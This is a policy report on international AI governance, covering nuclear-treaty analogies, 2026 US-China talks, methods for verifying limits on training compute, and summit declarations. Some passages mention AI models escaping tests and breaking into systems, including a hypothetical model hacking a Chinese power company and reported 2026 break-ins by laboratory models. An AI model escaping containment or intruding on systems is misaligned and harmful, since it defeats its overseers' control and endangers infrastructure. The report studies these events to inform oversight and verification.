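Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, most members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check their nuclear material. In return, they keep the right to civilian nuclear technology, and other members promise to help them benefit from it. The five countries that tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 may keep theirs, but must negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

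The IAEA's checks, known as safeguards, work like an audit. A country with a reactor reports how much uranium and plutonium it has, where the material is and when it moves. Inspectors check these records against what they find and measure, and use seals and cameras to monitor the material between visits. They look for the loss of a "significant quantity", which for plutonium is eight kilograms, roughly what a country would need for a first bomb. They aim to detect the loss of separated plutonium within about a month, because the country could quickly turn it into a weapon.

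The bargain makes restraint easier to accept. A country that had to give up power stations and medical isotopes along with the bomb might refuse to sign. A country that depends on imported fuel and equipment also has something to lose by cheating, especially since the main suppliers generally sell only to countries that accept inspections. The NPT therefore uses access to technology the way trade regulators use access to a market.

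Safeguards have the same weakness as other inspections of declared sites. Iraq was a member in good standing until inspectors discovered, after the 1991 Gulf War, that it had been running a secret weapons programme. The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement that gives inspectors more information, short-notice access to more places, and the right to take samples that can reveal traces of undeclared nuclear work.

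North Korea joined the NPT, then announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Members still disagree about whether it legally left. Access to civilian nuclear technology can also help a country that later wants weapons. India, which never joined the NPT, made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes.

### What carries over to AI

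The researchers in Hatz's review often use nuclear history to work out what would fail with AI and why, and most do not propose copying a nuclear institution. The treaties suggest looking for three conditions: objects that inspectors can count, few enough parties to reach a deal, and some idea of what a rival would gain by cheating.

Frontier AI partly meets the first condition. Mahley objected to biological inspections on the grounds that nobody could list the relevant sites. A list of the data centres big enough for frontier training would be short, more like a list of chemical plants than of biology laboratories. But copies of model weights, and the small clusters that can run or modify them, would be as hard to list as laboratories.

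Even a complete count of chips would be less informative than a count of missiles. The INF Treaty banned the missiles it covered wherever they were, but a chip in a data centre may be doing something permitted, such as weather forecasting. In this respect chips are more like the uranium in a civilian reactor, which a country may own but not use for certain purposes. Hickey, whose work Hatz reviews, draws on the INF Treaty to argue that designers should make restricted AI systems easier to tell apart from permitted ones, so that inspectors have something to check.

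The covers on Russian warheads suggest that a treaty could avoid much of the secrecy that hampers AI testers by limiting things that inspectors can count from the outside, such as chips in a building. Such counts may be a crude measure of danger, but the nuclear negotiators accepted a similar compromise when they counted a bomber as one warhead.

The second condition looks favourable for now, since the United States and China have most of the leading developers. But both nuclear treaties suffered because China was outside them. A US-China agreement on AI could suffer in the same way if a third country caught up while the United States and China held back.

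The third condition is the hardest to meet. American officials could tolerate some doubt about how many warheads Russia had because they knew roughly how much a few extra would matter. Nobody knows what a state would gain from secretly training a model with twice the permitted compute. It might get slightly better software, or a system that speeds up the next round of research enough to create a lasting lead. Until governments understand this better, cautious ones will want either stricter verification than New START had or limits low enough that a modest violation would not be dangerous.

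An NPT for AI would also face a fairness problem. Emery-Xu and colleagues, also in Hatz's review, propose an "NPT+" that would let a limited number of states have advanced AI, restrict how they use it and share the benefits with the rest. This could persuade countries without frontier developers to stay out of the race. It would not by itself restrain the United States or China, which would be in the position of the five recognised nuclear powers and would also need INF-style limits on each other.

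Sharing the benefits of AI would also need more care than sharing reactors. A country with a civilian reactor still needs years of difficult work to build a bomb, but someone with a model's weights may be able to remove its safeguards quickly. Members would be safer offering access to models on guarded servers than handing over copies. Recipients might prefer copies, however, because access can be cut off, as happened when Washington shut down Claude in June 2026.

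### The case against copying arms control

Critics doubt that arms control suits AI because it is general-purpose and developed largely by private companies. The Pentagon and the Soviet army could give up medium-range missiles without closing any civilian businesses, while a cap on AI training would limit products that hospitals, banks and software companies want. The 2001 biological weapons talks also showed that concerns about commercial secrets can strongly influence treaty negotiations.

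The objection is stronger against an INF-style ban on advanced AI than against inspection. Nuclear power is also commercial, as are the chemical plants that inspectors visit under the Chemical Weapons Convention. In both cases, governments accept the treaty obligations and impose them on companies by law. But those inspectors look for a few dangerous substances in industries that change slowly. AI inspectors would have to keep revising what they look for, and the companies would have far more money at stake.

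A second objection is that arms control usually comes late. The world's nuclear stockpile peaked at about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s, four decades after the first bomb, according to NTI's *The End of New START*, and has since fallen to roughly 12,000. An earlier, bolder proposal, the Baruch Plan of 1946, would have given an international body control of dangerous nuclear work everywhere. Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to lock in American dominance, and that rivals would treat a similar AI proposal the same way. Zaidi and Dafoe draw a more hopeful lesson, that a shock can briefly make radical proposals respectable. An AI disaster might have the same effect, but governments would be foolish to wait for one.

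A treaty can be useful even if it eventually collapses. The INF Treaty lasted 31 years and New START lasted 15, and an AI agreement that held for even five years could cover a period of very rapid change. Some benefits of the nuclear treaties also outlasted them, because a country that wants its destroyed missiles back has to build new ones. A cap on AI training would have less lasting effect, because once it ended, a developer could start a larger run as soon as it had the chips, using whatever better methods researchers had found in the meantime.

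The terms for leaving an AI agreement would therefore matter more than they did for missiles. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, surveyed arms control and environmental treaties and found that most only explain how a dissatisfied member can leave, and none sets conditions for ending the treaty altogether. Finke proposes an initial fixed period, during which a new organisation would work out when it was safe to relax the limits. A member could withdraw early in extraordinary circumstances, with four months' notice. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken about that long, so the remaining members would have some time to respond if an outsider began to build one.

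## United States and China: checking limits on AI development

Most leading AI developers are in the United States or China, so a limit that both governments accepted would cover most frontier training. Presidents Trump and Xi met three times in 2026 and discussed AI each time. They agreed to keep talking and to open a channel for emergencies, but neither accepted a limit on what his country's laboratories may build.

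### From Beijing to Shenzhen

There had been no official talks on AI safety for two years when Trump visited Beijing in May. After the visit, China's foreign ministry said the two governments would hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Washington did not issue a matching statement at first, as Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* notes.

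*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the texts that the two governments each published after the September summit in Washington. In both, the governments promise a dialogue on "risks and benefits" and a communication channel for incidents. The White House said the leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name, but the Chinese version uses "AI".

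It is unclear what kind of incident would justify using the U.S.-China incident channel, or what each side would have to tell the other (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

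The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. They agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, and Trump said they had discussed superintelligence without defining it, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). In its account, China said that AI should stay "always under human control", according to Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed, more specifically, that no major military operation should start without a human involved (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how this agreement would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

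Neither government has announced a limit on training or releasing AI models, or a right to inspect the other's data centres. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power.

The incident channel could still be useful. If an American model escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese power company, a quick message that this was an accident might stop Beijing from treating it as an attack. But Chinese officials would have to decide whether to believe the message, and even honest early accounts can be wrong. Anthropic, for example, took about six weeks to correct its own account of its models' break-ins.

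### Why a foreign regulator's word is not enough

European regulators could rely on America's aviation regulator because no government gains from an unsafe airliner. The United States and China can't assume the same about frontier AI, because each government would be certifying models from laboratories that it wants to stay ahead. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, assume that states will be involved in the largest future AI projects. If so, a regulator might be certifying its own government's work.

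The two governments also suspect each other's motives. Kratsios alleged in a White House memo that Chinese organisations were running "industrial-scale" operations to take American developers' most advanced AI, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026). *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster, warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain China's rise.

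When an interviewer asked Vice President JD Vance whether the United States would consider a pause if the risks became intolerable, he said he didn't know, because China might not pause as well (AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies*). This is the racing game, in which each side has little reason to trust the other's promise to hold back unless it can check that promise.

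### From promises to checkable claims

A promise to keep AI under human control is too vague to check. Negotiators would have to turn it into claims about particular models, chips or data centres, and each claim would leave something uncertain.

| What the agreement limits | A claim that inspectors could check | What would remain uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | No run used more than 10²⁶ operations unless the country declared it first | Whether better methods make a smaller run just as dangerous |
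| Dangerous capabilities | This exact model scored below an agreed level on agreed tests | Whether the tests reveal everything the model can do |
| Internal use | The weights stayed in a named data centre, and its logs account for all their use | Whether the permitted work is speeding up research on the next model |
| Release | The developer did not offer the model widely until it had passed the tests | Whether copies of the weights exist elsewhere |

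*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), which draws on 18 expert interviews, describes the main task for inspectors as identifying the models, data and code a country used, so that they can run agreed tests on them. Inspectors must confirm that the country described its declared work accurately and that it did no other large-scale work in known or hidden data centres. The paper covers only work that uses thousands of advanced chips for several months, which would exclude smaller projects. Baker and colleagues warn that a country could prove it had obeyed a technical limit without showing that the limit made anyone safer.

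War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* considers an agreement on training compute, under which each country would declare in advance any run above a certain size and let the other monitor it. Advance notice would plausibly suit both sides if they expected development to continue, thought a small lead would not become a lasting monopoly, and stood to lose more from an emergency response to a surprise than they would gain from secrecy. A government that expected even a brief lead to be decisive would have good reason to hide its runs.

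Rules for AI in weapons would be harder to check. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) finds workable ways to verify some agreements about data centres, but finds severe political obstacles to detailed rules for mobile devices such as weapons. An outsider can't tell from a drone's flight whether an officer or a program chose the target. The only limit that Bessent says the presidents agreed on is therefore among the hardest to verify.

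### Inspectors, chips and cables

*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), co-written by Chinese and Western researchers, divides verification into oversight-based, infrastructure-based and proof-based approaches. The first appears to cover inspections and interviews, the second monitored chips and cables, and the third mathematical or repeated checks of a computation.

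Inspections need the least new technology. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could start immediately if governments let them in. The inspectors would visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none were removed. Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips from the factory than search for secret data centres, because few companies supply the chips and several small sites can increasingly work together as one. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, calculates that many steps in the chip supply chain have only one to three companies, while each of the dual-use goods on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has between six and 59 manufacturers.

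Once inspectors know where the chips are, they have to find out what the chips are doing. One method, compute accounting, checks how much of a data centre's capacity the operator can account for. Suppose a data centre has 50,000 chips that each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, or about 6.3 × 10²⁶ a year in total. To rule out a secret run of 10²⁶ operations, the operator has to account for about 84% of that capacity. A data centre that leaves 10% unexplained would therefore pass, but two of them together would have enough unexplained capacity for a secret run of that size, so inspectors have to add up the gaps across the whole country.

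A trusted server could also check a chip's location by sending it a request and timing the reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server. The chip signs its reply with a secret key, so anyone who extracted the key could have a device elsewhere reply in its place. Scher and Thiergart therefore think chips probably need better protection against tampering before this method is reliable.

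An alternative is to attach monitoring devices to existing chips. In a design called FlexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantee), a secure processor sits beside the chip and can compare the contents of its memory with the work the operator declared. An enclosure would destroy the chip if anyone tampered with it. Network taps would record what chips send one another. Power meters could help inspectors estimate how much computing took place, but inspectors would struggle to identify the type of work from electricity use alone.

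Scher and Thiergart are especially hopeful about limiting the connections between chips. Large training runs require chips to exchange huge amounts of data, whereas answering customers in text requires very little. An agreement could divide a data centre into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones between groups. At the same speed per chip, one group working alone for a year could perform about 1.6 × 10²⁴ operations, far below a limit of 10²⁶. To check compliance, inspectors would need to see the cables but not any code.

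### Checking a computation without seeing the model

Inspectors could also check a training run by having small parts of it repeated. The developer would declare its code and data, save copies of the model at intervals, and give inspectors a digital fingerprint of each copy. The fingerprint reveals nothing about the model but stops the developer from substituting a different copy later. Inspectors would choose a few intervals at random. A data centre that both countries trusted would then re-run the training from one saved copy to the next and report only whether the results matched.

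Computers can give slightly different answers when they repeat this kind of calculation, so engineers would have to control the differences or allow for them. The shared data centre is a bigger difficulty. Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order", since each country would put its most valuable software into a building that the other had helped to secure.

A similar approach could let American testers examine a Chinese model without seeing its weights or revealing their test questions. The model and the test would run inside a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a chip that runs only code both sides have approved. Each side would receive only the score and proof that the tested model was the one the developer had trained or deployed. If this worked, it would remove much of the secrecy problem that Britain's testers face even among allies.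 Simple versions may be available soon, but existing chips may not be secure enough against a determined state, and the test itself would also have to be good.

A simpler check tests whether a chip is busy without showing the auditor what it is computing. Belfield describes a proposal to send a cryptographic puzzle to randomly chosen chips. If a chip doesn't reply in time, it may be working on an undeclared training run.

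### People who know

A government can hide a data centre more easily than it can keep everyone who works there quiet. Western governments learned the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme from a defector. An AI agreement could make such reports easier by giving staff a confidential way to contact inspectors. Inspectors could also interview engineers separately and compare their answers.

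The more people know about a secret project, the more likely it is that one of them will report it. Suppose, for illustration, that each person who knows about a violation has a 0.5% chance of reporting it in a given year. The chance that at least one person reports it that year is about 92% if 500 people know, and about 22% if 50 do. These figures assume that people decide independently, which they may not do if the government punishes the first person who speaks. AI could reduce the number of people a secret project needs.

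Intelligence agencies would add evidence from satellites, intercepted messages and human sources. Neither the United States nor China needs the other's permission to collect it, and both presumably do so already. But it is difficult for a country to share intelligence without revealing how it got it. This was one reason the United States took years to convince all of NATO that Russia had a banned missile.

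The methods differ greatly in how soon countries could use them, according to the surveys by Scher and Thiergart and by Baker and colleagues.

| Method | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips in data centres | Usable now, given access | Chips that the country did not declare |
| Whistleblowing and interviews | Needs little preparation | Few people may know, and they may be loyal |
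| National intelligence | Already established | Hard for other countries to verify |
| FlexHEG devices | One version could take less than two years to design and test | Both sides must trust the device |
| Network taps and power meters | Need research, manufacture and installation | Logistical problems and unsolved technical ones |
| Security features inside chips | Some versions are common already, but not secure enough | Countries may distrust the supplier and have to replace older chips |
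| Re-running work in a shared data centre | Both sides must build and secure the site first | Exposure of valuable software |

### What several imperfect checks can do together

Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of verification, so that one can catch what another misses. If three checks each have a 50% chance of catching a violation and they fail independently, the chance that all three miss it is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%, so together they catch it 87.5% of the time.

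That figure drops if the checks fail for the same reason. Suppose one weakness defeats all three checks in a quarter of cases, perhaps because the same company made all the devices. In the remaining cases, each check catches the violation two-thirds of the time, so each still has an overall detection rate of half.

| How the checks fail | Chance that at least one catches the violation |
|---|---|
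| Independently | 87.5% |
| For the same reason in a quarter of cases | about 72% |
| Always for the same reason | 50% |

This is a good argument for combining very different methods. An engineer could still report a violation if a chip were faulty, and a power meter would give the same reading even if engineers stayed silent out of loyalty. But adding a third network tap from the same factory might achieve very little, because it could share the other taps' flaws.

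More checks also produce more false alarms. If each of the three wrongly signals a violation in 5% of years, an innocent country will face at least one false alarm about one year in seven. The agreement would need a way to investigate alarms before either government responded with a large training run of its own.

### An AI counterpart to the nuclear agency and treaty

Belfield proposes four institutions, all of which use access to advanced chips as an incentive:

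- **Domestic regulation.** Developers would tell their government about frontier training runs in advance and assess the risks. Regulators might eventually approve each run and each release. Laboratories would also have to improve their security, which in 2024 was too weak to reliably keep out criminal gangs.
- **An International AI Agency.** It would grow out of the existing network of government testers, help countries share the benefits of AI, and check that national regulators met common standards, eventually by inspecting data centres.
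- **A Secure Chips Agreement.** Each advanced chip would have a unique number in a registry, and auditors would check at random that it was where its owner said. Countries whose regulation the agency had not certified could not import such chips.
- **A joint project.** The United States, its allies and private companies would gradually bring their frontier training together at a few secure sites.

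The plan resembles the proposal by Trager and colleagues to certify jurisdictions, but its sanction applies to chips, which are easier to identify than goods made with uncertified AI. It could work well on countries that import their chips. It would do little to constrain the United States, which leads the chip coalition, and would constrain China less each year. Bessent said in November that China had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the best that American rules let it buy, as it tried to build its own supply. He thought China was probably many years behind.

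The joint project could also make an agreement with China harder. Belfield presents it as less adversarial than a purely national project and includes agreements with adversaries as its last phase. But Beijing would probably see it as the West combining its resources to win.

### Warning signs and brakes

Countries that refuse to slow down now might still agree on what would make them slow down later. For example, they could agree that if a model passes a set test of weapons skills, its developer may not release it widely until further tests show that the risk is under control. Baker and colleagues give a similar rule as an example of something inspectors could verify. Both countries might also agree to pause their largest training runs if AI doubled the speed of a laboratory's own research.

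Agreeing in advance would save time in an emergency, and neither side would give up anything until the danger appeared. But each laboratory would have a reason to keep its measured results below the threshold. METR's work at Anthropic, where estimates of the research speed-up were close to 2, suggests that those results could depend heavily on the method of measurement and on evidence that outsiders can't see.

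Some proposals include a way to physically stop AI development. According to Finke, each country could hold a digital key to the other's AI data centres and stop them by withholding it. This would be a powerful deterrent, but either country could also use it as a weapon, shutting down the other's hospitals and banks along with its training runs. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement. The accused country could veto its own punishment if there were only two members, so the agreement would probably need other members with a vote.

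### When the limits should end

An agreement also has to say when countries may relax its limits. Finke argues that the condition for doing so should above all reflect the real level of risk. It should also leave governments enough freedom, be easy to verify and have worked in earlier treaties. A fixed end date is easy to verify, but developers could spend the final months preparing a surge.

The members could instead let a council of experts decide when it was safe to continue. Governments might be reluctant to join if they expected to disagree with the council about which risks matter most. Finke suggests that the council might judge narrower questions agreed in advance, such as whether researchers had solved a particular safety problem.

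Finke proposes four months' notice for early withdrawal, which is short by the standards of other treaties. This notice period would also affect the two countries differently, because American models are, by Finke's estimate, about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. If China withdrew, the United States would start with a lead longer than the notice period, but if the United States withdrew, China would be trying to catch up with a country that was free to accelerate.

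### Can a cap on compute keep up?

A cap on training compute doesn't stop progress, because researchers keep finding better data and methods. Suppose these improvements halve the compute needed for a given level of ability every year. After three years, a run at the limit of 10²⁶ operations would produce a model as capable as one that needed 8 × 10²⁶ at the start. To hold ability steady, the members would have to lower the cap to about 1.25 × 10²⁵. A 100-day run at that cap would need about 3,600 chips instead of 29,000, so it would be much easier to hide.

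Belfield's plan assumes more compute will continue to drive progress. He thought a training run could reach 2 × 10²⁹ operations by 2030 and need 5 gigawatts of electricity, as much as a city of a million people. A run that size would be hard to overlook. But Scher and Thiergart point out that large runs are concentrated in a few places because they are legal. After a ban, a cheating country would have reason to spread the work out, so inspectors might have to monitor even fairly small data centres.

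The cap could still give safety researchers more time, because a country that reached it would have to wait for better methods instead of buying more chips. Members would need to review the cap often and combine it with tests of what models can do. Frequent changes would be difficult if the treaty required both legislatures to approve each one, so the technical limits would have to be in an annex that officials could revise.

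### Secrecy, access and political will

Scher and Thiergart think countries could probably verify many agreements even if they needed them very soon. Most of the verification methods they survey need years of research first, but physical access can often make up for missing technology. If a chip has no technical means of showing what it is doing, an inspector can examine the code on site.

But neither country wants to give that access to the other. The American government accuses China of industrial-scale theft and is unlikely to let Chinese inspectors near the best American models. China would also be wary of devices that report to a foreign power. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over fears that the company's H20 chips contained backdoors, which Nvidia denied. The tools that would protect secrets are mostly unfinished, so for now each side would have to accept either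 weak checks or a serious risk of exposing its secrets.

Simple counts that don't require looking inside the machines would be a reasonable start, as they were for covered Russian warheads. Baker's earlier study, *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023), recommends building an incomplete system early, with legal powers and precedents that would let governments close the gaps quickly if a crisis persuaded them to. However, a weak system could reassure governments more than it should.

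Baker and colleagues suggest that if the United States could verify how foreign customers used its chips, it could forbid particular uses instead of refusing sales to whole countries. American companies would sell more, and China would get better chips in return for accepting monitoring. That offer becomes less attractive as China's own chips improve. Existing export controls make an agreement simpler to verify by concentrating chips in fewer countries, but they also give China a reason to build factories that no American supplier can help to track.

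Some people want the United States to stay ahead instead of making a deal. Scher and Thiergart accept that if strict chip controls and very strong security preserved the American lead, Washington might control frontier development through domestic law alone, at least for a while. In November, Bessent similarly called the lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. This approach avoids inspections, but it requires the United States to regulate its own laboratories by law, which it has not yet done. It also leaves China free to take greater risks while trying to catch up.

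Support for limits is weak among the two countries' leaders. In Shenzhen, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Xi spoke more favorably of cooperation, but he didn't offer inspections either. The companies have shown more interest. On 28 July, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government to support tools for pacing the development of automated AI, as Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* recounts. Governments could fund and test such tools without first agreeing on a limit.

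In *How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous*, Gewirtz and Sheehan (2026) write that neither country is ready to slow down but that the two have plenty to discuss. Thorbecke's aim for the talks is similarly modest, that each side should learn enough about the other's fears and precautions to keep suspicion from becoming an excuse for recklessness. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where they could start by defining an "incident" and explaining how the promise about military decisions would work.

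## From summit declarations to the Manchester Compact: do shared standards lead to binding duties?

Britain takes over the chair of the G20 after the Miami summit, and its prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants the group to agree on a "Manchester Compact" for AI safety. Governments and companies have signed international texts on frontier AI since 2023, but none is legally binding. Defenders see these texts as groundwork for a treaty, while critics think they help governments avoid one.

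### From Bletchley to Seoul

In November 2023, the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration at a summit in England. The signatories acknowledged that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm, deliberately or by accident, and promised to study the risks together, but they accepted no limits. The next day a smaller group of governments, without China, agreed with leading companies that public bodies should test new models before release.

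Companies made more specific promises at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Sixteen companies, including the leading American developers and China's Zhipu, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. Each promised to publish, before the next summit, the level at which it would consider a model's risks intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the risks below that level. States make similar promises of restraint in arms control agreements. But each company chose its own level, and nobody had the authority to check whether it kept its promise.

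Ten governments, including the United States but not China, signed a short declaration of their own in Seoul, as did the EU. In February 2025, China signed a broad statement at a summit in Paris, but the United States and Britain declined. The split had widened by the summer of 2026, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026).

### The Call for Control and the Paris Declaration

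On 21 September 2026 the leaders of Finland and Norway published an appeal that went further, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). Its 22 signatories come from 20 countries and the European Commission, and include Germany's chancellor, Canada's prime minister and Kenya's president. They want companies to accept mandatory testing before release, and governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to "explore creating" an institution that could set standards, "enable verification" and convene states when models cross certain ability thresholds.

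This text comes closer to arms control than any other in the series, but its wording is cautious. Agreeing to explore an institution does not commit signatories to founding it, and an institution that enables verification might only supply tools for others to use. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed by the next day.

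Seven weeks later, President Macron hosted a meeting that produced the Paris Declaration. *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026) lists six governments and ten companies as signatories on the first day, 9 November. *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026) gives the next day's list, which adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone and omits Japan's Sakana AI, for a total of nine governments and nine companies. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part, but that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

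The signatories promise to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models, publish their non-sensitive findings in a standard format, and set up ways to share early warnings. Developers also commit to being able to shut down models under their control, including during training and internal use in the laboratory, where the 2026 break-ins began.

The commitments are worded more weakly on harder subjects. Developers only "acknowledge" the risk that people will strip the safeguards from open models, and policy makers only "recognize the need" for laws on who is responsible for large-scale damage, including across borders.

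The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) and the Dutch version include the word "verification" in a sentence about urgent priorities, but the Canadian version omits it, perhaps because Ottawa posted an earlier draft. None of the commitments that follow assigns verification to an international body. Instead, companies are to meet safety standards "established or recognized" by national authorities, with independent evaluators involved. A regulator could therefore recognise another country's standard, much as in trade. Developers need to support outside evaluation only where it is "appropriate" and fits existing arrangements, so OpenAI and Anthropic can probably comply by keeping their current outside assessors.

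The French safety group CeSIA complained that the Paris text has no means of enforcement, and Stanciuc notes that it sets no shared limits on risk. It also has no procedure for ratification, penalties or disputes. Governments sometimes state that they are not binding themselves. Three days after the Paris meeting, Britain and Norway signed a statement on AI cooperation that expressly creates no legal rights or obligations (Cabinet Office, *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

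| Text | US and Chinese signatures | Main content | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Both governments | Study the risks together | Nobody |
| Seoul company commitments, 2024 | Leading US companies and one Chinese company at first | Publish risk limits, and stop if a model would exceed them | The companies themselves |
| Call for Control, September 2026 | Neither government | Mandatory testing; explore a new institution | Independent evaluators, and perhaps the institution |
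| Paris Declaration, November 2026 | Neither government; several US companies | Common evaluation, incident sharing, ways to shut models down | National authorities and independent evaluators |
| Manchester Compact, proposed for 2027 | Not yet open for signature | Human control, openness, independent checks, public benefit | Independent experts, with details undecided |

### Burnham's plan for the G20

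Burnham presented the Compact to a parliamentary committee on 30 November. He wants countries to agree that people must be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, and that developers must be open about risks and report incidents quickly. He also wants independent experts to be able to check how developers manage those risks, and AI to benefit the public and stay out of the hands of bad actors. He is especially worried about AI systems that build their successors with little or no human involvement (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). The AI Security Institute is due to publish proposed standards before the Miami summit.

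The target for agreement is the G20 summit in November 2027, but Burnham accepts that governments may need to act sooner, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). The Compact so far has aims but no text. In his announcement, Burnham did not specify whether the Compact would be binding or who would choose the independent experts.

According to Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), which relays a Politico analysis, his model is Gordon Brown, the last British leader to chair the G20, who brought rich countries together to strengthen financial regulation after the 2008 crisis. Brown's G20 produced the Financial Stability Board, which has no binding powers, even though a very costly crisis had given governments strong reason to act.

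The G20 also starts from an unhelpful position. Before its innovation ministers met in North Carolina in September, a White House official said Washington would press members not to set up new AI oversight bodies (Stan (2026), in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*). The ministers then agreed on a statement warning against over-strict rules for technologies such as AI, according to RYT9's *G20 เห็นพ้องหลักการส่งเสริมนวัตกรรม AI เตือนกฎเข้มงวดเกินไปอาจฉุดเทคโนโลยี*. Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, thinks Britain can lead on preventing loss of control but needs the United States and China on board. Those two countries have so far preferred their own dialogue and incident channel, which Xinhua announced in September in *Urgent* (2026).

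### How a weak ozone treaty became a strong one

Negotiators have to define something before they can limit it. Supporters of the summits argue that each text supplies parts a treaty would need, such as a shared meaning for "serious incident", tests that different countries run in the same way, and officials who already know each other. Governments that suddenly wanted a treaty could then negotiate how strict to make it instead of spending a year on definitions. This preparation would be especially valuable if rapid progress becomes politically possible only in a crisis, as Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) suggests.

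The ozone treaties are the best precedent. In March 1985 governments adopted the Vienna Convention, which committed them to cooperate on research and exchange data about chemicals that might damage the ozone layer. Some had wanted to limit CFCs, the gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, but the others would not agree, so the convention required no cuts. The governments planned more talks on a protocol, an additional agreement with its own duties.

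In September 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol. Industrialised members had to freeze their consumption of five CFCs at 1986 levels, cut it by 20% from mid-1993 and halve it from mid-1998. They later brought the schedule forward and ended nearly all consumption by 1996.

Members also had to stop importing the chemicals from countries outside the protocol, and later to stop exporting to them. Such measures can put more pressure on outsiders as membership grows. Suppose staying out saves a country 10 a year but costs it 2 in lost trade for each member. With four members, the country still gains 2 by staying out. With six, it would lose 2, so it joins, which makes staying out more expensive for everyone else. Such measures need a large group at the start, so the negotiators kept the protocol from taking effect until at least 11 countries, with two-thirds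 of the world's 1986 consumption, had ratified it.

Developing countries got ten extra years to comply, but China and India still stayed out. Switching to substitutes would cost them money, and rich countries had caused most of the damage. In 1990 the members created a fund to pay developing countries' extra costs. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

The protocol is also easy to tighten. If members cannot reach consensus, a two-thirds vote can speed up cuts to chemicals already listed, and the new schedule binds everyone without new ratification. A cap on training compute would need a similarly quick procedure.

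It is hard to know how much the 1985 convention contributed. It gave governments a forum, shared data and a plan for further talks. But two months after they adopted it, British scientists reported the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. In 1986 DuPont, the largest CFC maker, came out in favour of international limits. American companies already faced controls at home and wanted foreign competitors to face them too. The convention probably helped governments reach an agreement but did little to persuade them to seek one.

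Climate negotiators later used the same design with worse results. They adopted a framework convention in 1992 and binding targets for rich countries in the 1997 Kyoto Protocol, but the United States never ratified Kyoto and Canada withdrew. Kyoto had no trade measures against outsiders, and fossil fuels were far more expensive to replace than CFCs.

The AI texts resemble the Vienna Convention, and governments have not yet agreed on an equivalent of the Montreal Protocol. A two-thirds rule based on AI computing power would give the United States a veto, since it hosts most of the world's supply. Burnham's offer to share the AI Security Institute's expertise with other countries is a little like the ozone fund. It might attract governments with no testers of their own, but it gives the United States and China little reason to join.

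### When soft rules delay hard ones

Critics worry that weak agreements make stronger measures less likely. Summits take up much of the limited time ministers and officials have. Voters may assume somebody has dealt with the problem. Companies get credit for promises they interpret themselves, and can then argue that a law would be redundant. A low standard can also be hard to raise, because the next negotiators start from the text everyone has already accepted.

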